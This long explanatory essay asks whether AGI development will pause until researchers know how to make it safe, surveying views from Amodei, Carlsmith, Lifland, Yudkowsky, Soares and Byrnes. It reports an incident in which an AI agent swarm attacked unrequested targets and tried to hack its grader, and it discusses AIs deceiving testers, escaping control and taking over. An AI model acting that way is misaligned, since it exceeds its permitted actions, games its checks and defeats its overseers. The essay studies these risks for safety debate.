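# Will AGI development pause until researchers know how to make it safe?

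## What it would mean to pause AGI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. A pause in its development would temporarily stop all training of more capable models so that researchers can work out how to make such systems safe. An open letter brought the idea to wide public attention in 2023. AI companies kept building more capable models, and by 2026 some of their own executives and staff were warning that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control the systems. The question is whether developers will stop, or leave a finished system unused, while the safety problems remain unsolved.

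### What the developers are trying to build

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes testing for this with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer a scale with levels. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) reports that a "competent AGI" on this scale does as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the Hendrycks definition on the grounds that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and to DeepMind's on the grounds that no system with finite resources could perform so well on such a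 wide range of tasks.

The dispute matters for a pause because a rule to stop short of AGI must specify where to stop. A company with its own idea of that point could pass everyone else's while believing it was following the rule. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) instead uses the jobs AI can automate as markers. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, looks first for an AI that fully automates AI research, and then for one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

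Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It may follow AGI closely, because AI research is intellectual work too. An AGI could help build a better model, which could help build a still better one, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a range of self-improvement, from models writing code to filter data, which they have done for years, to each model building its successor without humans intervening or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do the last of these yet but may be able to soon. If so, a developer that planned to stop between AGI and superintelligence might have little time to do so.

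Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and a pause would mainly give researchers more time for it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes a looser use of the word, in which aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. On that view, safety work and capability work are the same, and a pause would delay both. Most people who want a pause worry instead about loss of control. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use that term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

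### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and happens in stages that overlap in practice. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, then begin pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training uses more compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, than any other stage. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

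Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want, penalise the ones they don't, and run tests, repeating these steps until the results meet their specification. Then they build the model into a system with filters, tools and an interface. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. The company may use the system internally, sell access to it, or publish the model's weights. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

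A ban on large pre-training runs would leave important routes to better models open, because since the start of 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. Outsiders also know very little about the models that companies use only in-house, so a company could appear to have paused while its staff worked every day with a model nobody else had seen.

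### Four measures that share a name

People use "pause" to mean at least four different measures, and only one of them, a complete halt to training, is meant to keep AI capabilities at their current level.

Even a full halt would let some progress continue. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips. Any hardware that escapes a halt can therefore do more and more as methods improve. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in his own name.) Lifland asks for a pause in all AI research and development, not just training.

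Delaying one training run is a far weaker measure. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Yet in the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Both uses of "pause" make sense, because pre-training stops while the company's other research continues. Modelling by Lifland's group suggests that such a delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

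A release hold keeps a trained model from the public but lets its developer use it. This can prevent outsiders from misusing the model, but it may not slow the developer at all, because staff can use the model to help build its successor from the first day. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland likes the idea and would make the period longer.

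Waiting periods are a tool of pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expects progress to still seem fast. Pacing can work only if safety research makes progress while capabilities grow more slowly. If that research needs many years no matter what, pacing delays dangerous models, but they still arrive before researchers know how to make them safe.

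### Two orders of work

Carlsmith says safe development depends on three abilities. Safety progress is "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, or hold it back, when safety requires it. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), compares them to what an expedition needs in a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the ground: a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a weak flashlight to see it, and the self-control to wait until it has melted. A pause mostly tests capability restraint, but it also depends on risk evaluation, because developers won't stop for a risk they haven't recognized.

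In the same essay, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The frontier has to stay inside the range. One way to manage this for AGI is for researchers to extend the safety range to include AGI before anyone builds it. The other is to build AGI but not use it until researchers work out how to make it safe.

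Building AGI first may already exceed the range, in Carlsmith's terms, but it would give researchers the real system to study. Amodei similarly thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, but makes sense now because researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong. This reasoning is harder to extend to AGI because researchers cannot learn much from a system without running it, and an unsafe AGI may be dangerous to run even in a laboratory.

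For AGI development to pause until researchers know how to make it safe, developers would have to either stop before finishing the AGI they set out to build, or finish it and leave it unused. Nothing guarantees that they will do either. A developer could finish AGI before the safety work is done and start using it immediately, because it judges the risk acceptable or because a rival is close behind.

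Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that ends with the problem solved. He would prefer a series of checks, with a standard to meet at each new level of capability. He calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". The standard for a green light is disputed. Lifland wants developers to know "with high confidence" how to build existentially dangerous systems safely before anyone builds them. Some advocates suggest formal proof or near-unanimous agreement.

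Carlsmith thinks such demands can go too far, because people keep dying and other catastrophes remain possible during a pause. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two losses one counts. He expects safety research to achieve that easily for some years, though maybe not for decades. The calculation rests on the strong assumptions that everyone obeys the halt and that it ends when it should.

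### Where matters stand in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical problems that require new insight. The list was out of date within months. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. That month OpenAI head Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to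 a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek behind them. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current capabilities. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that a few months at most usually separate the American frontier companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It can also drop out of the race, but the companies that overtake it would still pose the risk.

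A leading developer that slows down until its rivals catch up gains months for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Much of the disagreement over what to do comes from the difference between these two estimates, and nobody has a good way to tell which is closer to the truth.

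There are roughly four views on what to do. Lifland and Hendrycks want a halt now. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a panel in November, where the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Amodei wants to pace development, because he thinks developers can build AI safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. In Carlsmith's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would pause only once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, and for a few years at most, because he thinks a longer delay would harm people now alive more than it helped them. Others would not slow down at all. Wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring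 on an AI winter, a long slump from which superintelligence might never emerge.

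## Why safety solutions might have to be ready before AGI is built

People who want the safety work done first usually rely on an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument is that the damage from an AGI that goes wrong may be impossible to undo, so the first attempt that matters has to succeed. Building AGI carefully takes longer than building it carelessly, and some of the extra time can't be shortened by hiring more people. Safety research can also change which kind of AGI developers build, but only if its results come early. If all of this is right, a developer who finishes AGI before turning to safety should expect to run out of time.

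### The first critical try

Engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and engineers improve the next design. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to build the next version. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places that point at the first moment, if there is one, when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Until then, people can survive a misaligned system and study what it did.

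A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) calls an attempt critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts, and illustrates this with two ways of stopping an asteroid. If engineers launch interceptors years ahead, they can watch one miss and send another, so they face a time limit. But if they build a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. AGI could involve both problems, since rivals could limit the time available and safety measures might not get a real test until the first sufficiently powerful system exists.

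Critics mostly accept that such a moment could come, but they think researchers can learn a great deal before it does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the commenters quote, expects plenty of feedback from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give their developers some chances to fix the problem. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough.

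A recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports them. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei believes that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. Nobody got hurt, and developers can now learn from the failure.

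Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this kind of learning but worries about whether people will learn enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he grants that ordinary human science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he uses the history of neural networks to show why the retries matter. For decades most networks used sigmoids, fragile functions that pass training signals badly through many layers. Researchers took that long to find and adopt a function that works much better, even though it is very simple and just outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try at alignment to rely on similarly fragile early methods.

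The two sides therefore disagree about how much carries over from AIs that couldn't overpower humanity to AIs that could. One commenter calls this a quantitative question that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle, which seems right, since nobody has data on AIs that could overpower humanity. Another points out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. Having only one try makes an error much more serious, but how likely an error is depends on how hard the problem is. Carlsmith would also like to avoid the situation altogether by ensuring that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

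### How much longer the careful path takes

In 2017 Yudkowsky quantified the second premise in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. It compares a responsible project, which builds an aligned advanced AI and hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, with a careless one, which cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned, unlimited superintelligence. Both have access to the same ideas about AGI capabilities and to similar computing resources. Its proposition is that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project "will require at least 50% longer serial time to complete" than the careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less.

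The careful project takes at least two years longer than the careless one, or at least 50% longer if the careless one takes less than four years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the careless project takes three years and the careful one therefore takes at least four and a half. If the careful project started six months before its rival, it would still finish at least a year later. To finish first, it would need a head start of more than eighteen months, and real leads are rarely that long. With a twelve-month head start, a careful developer could win only if the careless version of the whole project took less than two years.

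Given the 25% figure, the "responsible" project in this comparison may still have almost a three-in-four chance of failing. A developer that wanted to be 90% sure of success would presumably need longer, but the proposition doesn't specify how much.

Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly analogy. He thinks a project normally takes at least 50% longer when it has to meet any one of several strict demands, such as working the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand, or reliably avoiding a single catastrophic failure. An aligned AGI would have to meet several of these demands at once. He mentions space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times the usual amount per line. He also suggests that surgeons would work much faster if their patients were large plants and they could kill 10% of them.

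These comparisons are suggestive, but some measure money or effort rather than calendar time, and none comes from timing a careful and a careless version of the same project. Still, an extra 50% is a modest claim. Yudkowsky doubts that any experienced software manager would believe that making a partly superhuman intelligence safe and robust takes only 1.5 times as long as cutting all the corners.

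He also argues more directly that if a team doesn't fully understand its AGI, it has to strengthen everything, because it can't know which part will fail. The builders of the Space Shuttle, for example, didn't know in advance that the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would fail, so they couldn't put all their extra effort there. The AGI team has to build monitoring tools, perhaps including a separate AI to inspect the first one, and have people approve the system's major actions, so the system can go no faster than its human reviewers.

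### What a careful team might run into

In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017, Soares imagines a company called DeepAI that more or less understands how to build a system with general learning ability. If DeepAI ignored the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares lists seventeen kinds of discovery that might make the company stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

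The programmers might want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but find that its thoughts are too opaque or too scattered for any tool to classify. They might stop it from thinking about how to deceive people, and find that it can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. They might stop it from thinking about geopolitics and break the system, because an essential component had been using hypothetical geopolitical questions to manage an internal resource. Or the system might be easy to trick or blackmail, so that the team needs many months to harden it before exposing it to hostile people.

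Once a team notices the problem, it still has to fix it. Soares expects teams to be tempted to remove symptoms, because that is usually much easier than fixing causes. If they do, their detectors will eventually stop flagging problems while the system remains unsafe. A fix that works on a small test system may also take far longer to implement on the real one, just as adding a feature to Twitter is harder than adding it to a copy that someone wrote in an afternoon.

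Soares warns that the list is narrow and that the real trouble would probably start earlier, with a team that can see its system is hostile but doesn't know how to change it. Several entries are also dated, because they assume that programmers can give the system goals only through reward functions built from large amounts of data, whereas today's models accept instructions in plain English. That removes one obstacle, though a model that understands an instruction may still not pursue what its author intended. The broader point, that a single redesign can use up a company's entire lead of a few months, doesn't depend on any one entry.

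### Time that more staff cannot buy

A company facing delays would normally hire more people. Soares thinks that will not be enough, and he explains why with a toy model. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take one researcher 25 years, and adding people does not speed them up. Even if four researchers worked on all four pieces at once, the research would still take 25 years.

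Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the researchers have one year to spare. Someone speeds up AI progress by two years and in exchange gets all 900 of the divisible person-years done immediately. This trade saves a lot of work but is fatal, because AGI now arrives after 24 years and the remaining research needs 25. Soares uses this example against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities on the grounds that their work helps alignment even more.

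The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. As evidence that such long pieces of work exist, he cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which both needed somebody to spend years rethinking basic concepts. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, people who grew up with the flawed framework and are young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however many people join. Soares also doubts that alignment researchers "stack", meaning that four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer pushes in their own direction.

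One objection is that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as wartime crash programmes showed. Those who share Soares's view reply that alignment isn't yet engineering. Large teams could build a solution quickly once researchers knew what it would look like, but they don't know yet. But Soares thinks many people can study how current models behave in parallel. How much of the problem is serial therefore depends on whether such observation is enough, and that depends on how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

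Better tools might also let people do some serial work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Extra staff can't remove the waiting, but an accurate simulator could, because it would let the engineers test many changes at once. Epoch AI counts teams of AI agents among the technologies that let a project use more labour at the same time. If such teams can do conceptual research, the 25 years might shrink a lot. But Lifland and his colleagues don't think the world is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI.

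The serial argument is also a problem for supporters of a pause. A coordinated slowdown could provide enough time if the missing research needs a year or two. But if it needs 25 years, a six-month pause would accomplish very little by itself, and governments would have to keep a pause in place for that long.

### Starting before anyone sounds the alarm

Starting safety research early gives researchers a head start, and it can also influence which design AGI developers choose. When Soares published his list, an accompanying note argued that an AGI developer probably needs to have spent years steering towards designs that are relatively easy to align. Once developers have settled on a design, safety researchers have to work with whatever the developers build.

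This premise is now weaker. The leading companies have all settled on large neural networks, whose opacity worried Soares, and switching to a different kind of AI would mean abandoning what they have built. Safety results can still affect how companies train these networks and what they allow the networks to do, but Soares had a much larger influence in mind.

Many AI researchers used to say that AGI was too far off for useful safety work, which implied that they would begin when it came closer. Yudkowsky objects that they will get no signal that it is time to start. He cites an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who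 feigned indifference. People look around to see whether anyone else is worried, and everyone else is doing the same. A fire alarm gets people moving by making it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for AGI.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI has no such alarm. The signs will always be debatable, and even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

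By 2026, the frontier companies' own employees had warned that automated AI research may be close. That is about as clear a warning as anyone could expect, but a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If some of the safety research takes ten years, a warning two years ahead comes eight years too late.

### Legg's objection and Fermi's control rods

Yudkowsky once intended to build an AGI himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes how he realized he wasn't ready and had to stop. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised two objections in the comments to working out safety first. He wrote that a researcher without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. He also argued that working out safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that started with safety was unlikely to build AGI before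 others did, and its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

Yudkowsky answered that safety has to be part of an AGI's design and can't be added once the design is finished. He described research on safe AGI as AGI research that excludes unstable designs, so researchers can make progress on it before choosing a design. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, addressed the race to build AGI. He argued that a developer who would launch only a safe AGI can't finish one faster by leaving out safety, and that a developer who leaves it out anyway has no reason to want to finish sooner.

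Legg's second objection supports the case for a pause. He agreed with Yudkowsky that safety takes longer and concluded that the careful group loses. One reader replied that in that case "we're all doomed". Legg's point does undermine the hope that one careful group could solve the problem by itself while everyone else kept going. Another commenter suggested finishing the safety work and combining it with whatever AGI somebody else had built. That could work only if the two fit together, and Yudkowsky had just explained why he thought they wouldn't.

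Fermi's work is a counterexample to the claim that safety research needs a concrete design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that Fermi had the idea of control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow a chain reaction, before he built the first reactor. The rods worked as planned, and the reaction grew much as he had calculated. A sceptic replied that getting from the idea to a working rod must have taken more than 99% of the effort. Byrnes thinks alignment is in a worse position than that, as if Fermi wanted a neutron-absorbing material but didn't know of one, while a rival company kept purifying uranium on the theory that a bigger pile would make control rods easier to test. Fermi would already have a problem to work on, but he would need time to solve it.

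The comparison shows that people can sometimes design a safety mechanism before the machine exists. It doesn't show that they can for AGI, because nobody can calculate how a large neural network will behave the way Fermi could for his reactor. Byrnes himself wouldn't be surprised if most of the useful work had to wait for what he calls endgame safety, when AGI is nearly or already built. But if AGI arrives later, researchers will have more time for any work that doesn't have to wait.

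Someone can find a safety solution in time and still fail to get anyone to pay for it. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, at least two people independently worked out how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did, and described this in classified reports. The authorities judged the technical fix too expensive and instead used the manuals to tell operators to avoid those conditions. But the control system didn't display the value operators needed to follow that instruction, which had to be calculated by a computer in another building.

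### Could a provably safe design win?

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala explained the racing objection in more detail in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013). As they understood it, the Singularity Institute meant to develop a perfect theory of safe AI and then build an AGI from it before anyone else built one. They expected that a team willing to use messy, imperfect methods would have a decisive advantage over one that waited for a theory. They also thought that the proof of safety might contain a mistake, and that any real system would have to depart from the theory to run at all.

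They preferred a less ambitious plan with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. By their multiplication, that gives a 16% chance of a good outcome instead of 10%, before counting the greater likelihood that those pursuing perfect safety would lose the race. Their one exception was that pure theory might be the right bet, even at poor odds, if the first AGI were certain to improve itself explosively.

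Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% is an illusion. Suppose an AI rewrites itself n times, and each rewrite has an independent chance p of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a billion rewrites and a one-in-a-million risk each time, that is effectively zero. To have a 50% chance, the designers would have to get the risk per rewrite below about seven in ten billion. He argued that a team aiming for 40% never examines its design closely enough to discover that its real chance is zero.

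The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a huge number of rewrites with nobody catching the errors. If people check fifty successive models and each carries a 1% risk of an uncorrected failure, the chance of getting through all fifty is about 60%, which is frighteningly low but far from zero. The risk depends heavily on whether improvement comes in steps that people can inspect, which is one reason to object to an AI building its successors unsupervised.

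Other commenters proposed several layers of protection, so that an error in one wouldn't be fatal. Yudkowsky saw some value in tripwires, but mainly for learning that a whole approach is unsafe while there is still time to abandon it. He expected people to patch the problem and carry on instead. If he was right, the usefulness of a tripwire depends on whether the people using it are willing to stop.

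Fox and Sotala were right about the race to build AGI. The leading companies train enormous networks that nobody fully understands, and no provably safe design comes close to competing with them. Their lead doesn't make their approach safe, but it does mean that any safety solutions developed in advance need to work on systems like these.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

Amodei has a different objection to doing the work early. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, and in his September essay he compares studying the alignment risks of that period's models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He sees current models, in contrast, as a very rich source of evidence about alignment risks.

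Not everyone saw it that way at the time. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the best models then available. (He is no outsider to the industry, and in the same post Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

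Amodei is surely right that experiments on today's models teach more about deception by AI agents than experiments on the models of 2023 could. But his argument applies to experiments, and Soares thinks the bottleneck is conceptual work lasting many years. If Soares is right, three extra years would have been worth having even with only the models of 2023 to study. A pause in 2023 would also have delayed every later model, so researchers would still have been able to experiment on today's models when they arrived, with more theory and more trained people ready.

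Another problem with waiting for better models to study is that the next model will always be more informative than the current one, and at some point a model will be informative because it is dangerous. Amodei's timing depends on there being a period when models can misbehave in ways worth studying but can't yet do catastrophic damage. That period may well exist, but he thinks it could end soon. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

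### How complete a solution has to be

People in this debate don't agree on what "ready" means. At one extreme, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that a solution that only probably works isn't enough, because a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. When Hunt put this to Jan Leike, who was then leading AI safety work at OpenAI, Leike answered that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops.

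Hunt's standard would rule out AGI for ever, as Hunt more or less intends. Even Yudkowsky doesn't ask for that standard. In his 2026 essay he denies that mathematics could prove an AI safe even in principle, and in 2013 he was already complaining that critics mistook his position for a demand for perfection. He wants a design with no known reason to fail, made by people who have looked hard for such reasons. Byrnes similarly wants a plan that researchers have strong reason to believe would produce a safe and beneficial AGI if carried out, and he doesn't think anyone has one.

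Amodei's standard is that the risks be "very small", which he believes developers can achieve with the right choices. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, in which doing the job well and with moderate caution makes the risk acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't believe the same approach will be enough for superintelligence, and he complains that Amodei asserts that it will be without arguing for it.

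How long a pause would have to be depends largely on the safety standard chosen. A company that only has to fix the faults it has found in its latest model may finish in weeks. Karnofsky wanted science good enough to quickly detect early signs of any catastrophic capability that developers weren't ready for. He thought it could plausibly be right to spend decades paused, or moving forward in small steps with pauses between them.

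The standards also differ in what happens while nobody knows whether AI can be built safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, while Lifland wants developers to wait until they know how to do it. Neither condition is met in December 2026, so development would continue under Amodei's standard but not under Lifland's.

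## Why a finished AGI would probably not be left unused

A developer that finishes AGI before the safety work is done could, in principle, keep the system switched off, or run it only in a sealed laboratory, for the years or decades that researchers need. The idea is attractive because nobody has to stop AI progress in advance, and researchers get to study the real system instead of a weaker one. But the wait would end if, at any point in those years, someone stole the AGI, someone else built another, a government insisted on having it, or the developer gave in to using it, even inside the company.

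### What could end the wait

The developer would be the first to be tempted to use a finished AGI, even if it held back the release. Amodei's proposed waiting period before new models are used in AI research would be pointless if companies already left unreleased models alone. Some uses would be hard to object to. Staff might ask the AGI to look for flaws in its own training, which is the sort of work the wait is supposed to allow, and then to write the code that fixes them. After a year of this, the company would depend on the AGI, even if its official position was still that the system was not in use.

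Byrnes doubts that a company would refuse to run an AGI it knew had bad motives, because the AGI could make money immediately. He points out that slave labour can be profitable even when the slaves hate their master and are looking for a chance to revolt. He imagines a firm called Everything, Inc., which uses millions of AGIs to found and run businesses and spends the profits on chips to run more of them. Its staff would need a whole research project to understand what even one AGI was doing, and a competitor that supervised its AGIs less would overtake the firm. Most people might prefer to keep AGI as an adviser, but a single person could start a company like this.

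An unused AGI could also be stolen. A model's weights are a file, so a thief needs to copy them only once, and the developer may not notice because it still has the original. Anthropic delayed its latest training run partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that the company wasn't satisfied with how well they were protected. An idle AGI would be worth far more to a thief than any current model, and its owner would have to guard it for decades.

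A government could also demand the system or take over the work. If a pause exempted national security, development might move from civilian companies to the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less skill at alignment. A government might even sign an agreement to pause and then break it. Byrnes mentions the Soviet Union, which ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued a massive weapons programme.

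### Leaving the work until AGI exists

Even if all four conditions held for a while, researchers would still have to use the time well. Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, accepts that some safety work has to wait until the end. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But he objects to two conclusions people draw from this.

One argument is that developers should hurry to the endgame so that this important work can begin. Byrnes answers that the endgame will come anyway, and that bringing it forward by some years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years instead of working.

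Another view is that researchers should save their effort for the endgame, when they will know how AGI works and have test results to study. Byrnes agrees that they will know more, but he thinks they will be much worse off in other ways. If they don't deploy soon, somebody less careful probably will. Extra staff won't help much, because conceptual research has to proceed step by step, and so does building and debugging any large tools that safety turns out to require. Even a correct idea may take years to win people over. Geologists were slow to accept plate tectonics, as biologists were with evolution, and in many such cases the idea was accepted only after the holdouts died.

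Finding a flaw doesn't tell researchers how to fix it, either. Suppose a laboratory has a near-AGI that reliably deceives its testers. Researchers may think they have solved the problem when they have only made the deception harder to detect. Or they may discover that the whole approach is wrong and they need to start again, just when rivals are about to finish systems built the same way. In that case, an idle AGI would be useful only as a warning.

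One commenter on *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* gave a reason to want the endgame sooner. Suppose three companies have the most powerful models and one of them cares mainly about safety. If AI starts doing most research now, perhaps a third of that research goes to alignment. If it starts in two years, there might be eight such companies, and the share might be only an eighth. The point about the number of companies is fair, but the argument works only if AI systems weaker than AGI can do useful alignment research without causing a catastrophe, as the commenter acknowledged.

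Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher, has suggested that people will deal with problems as they come up, because AGI won't arrive overnight. Byrnes replies that its arrival could be neither instant nor slow. The important period is between when a new kind of AI causes problems that everyone can see and when it can permanently escape human control. Byrnes guesses that this could be a couple of years, or even zero. He also doubts that people reliably solve a problem once it is obvious, since everyone knows about pandemics and almost everyone is still vulnerable to the next one.

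Byrnes's estimate of the gap assumes that AGI will come from a new algorithm resembling the one in the human cortex, which few people would notice until it suddenly worked very well. That assumption may be wrong. If AGI comes from large language models instead, the warning period has already begun, since incidents like the one at Hugging Face have happened in public. In both cases, Byrnes doubts the response, and he asks who "we" is when someone says that "we" will stop using dangerous AGIs until the problem is solved.

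### How soon somebody else would have one

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five rivals will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He thinks that if all the strongest developers held back together, they would only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

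Nobody can measure how quickly AGI would spread, but several groups measure how quickly open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones. Once a capability is in an open-weight model, no developer can hold it back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matches an open-weight model to the first publicly available proprietary model that scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

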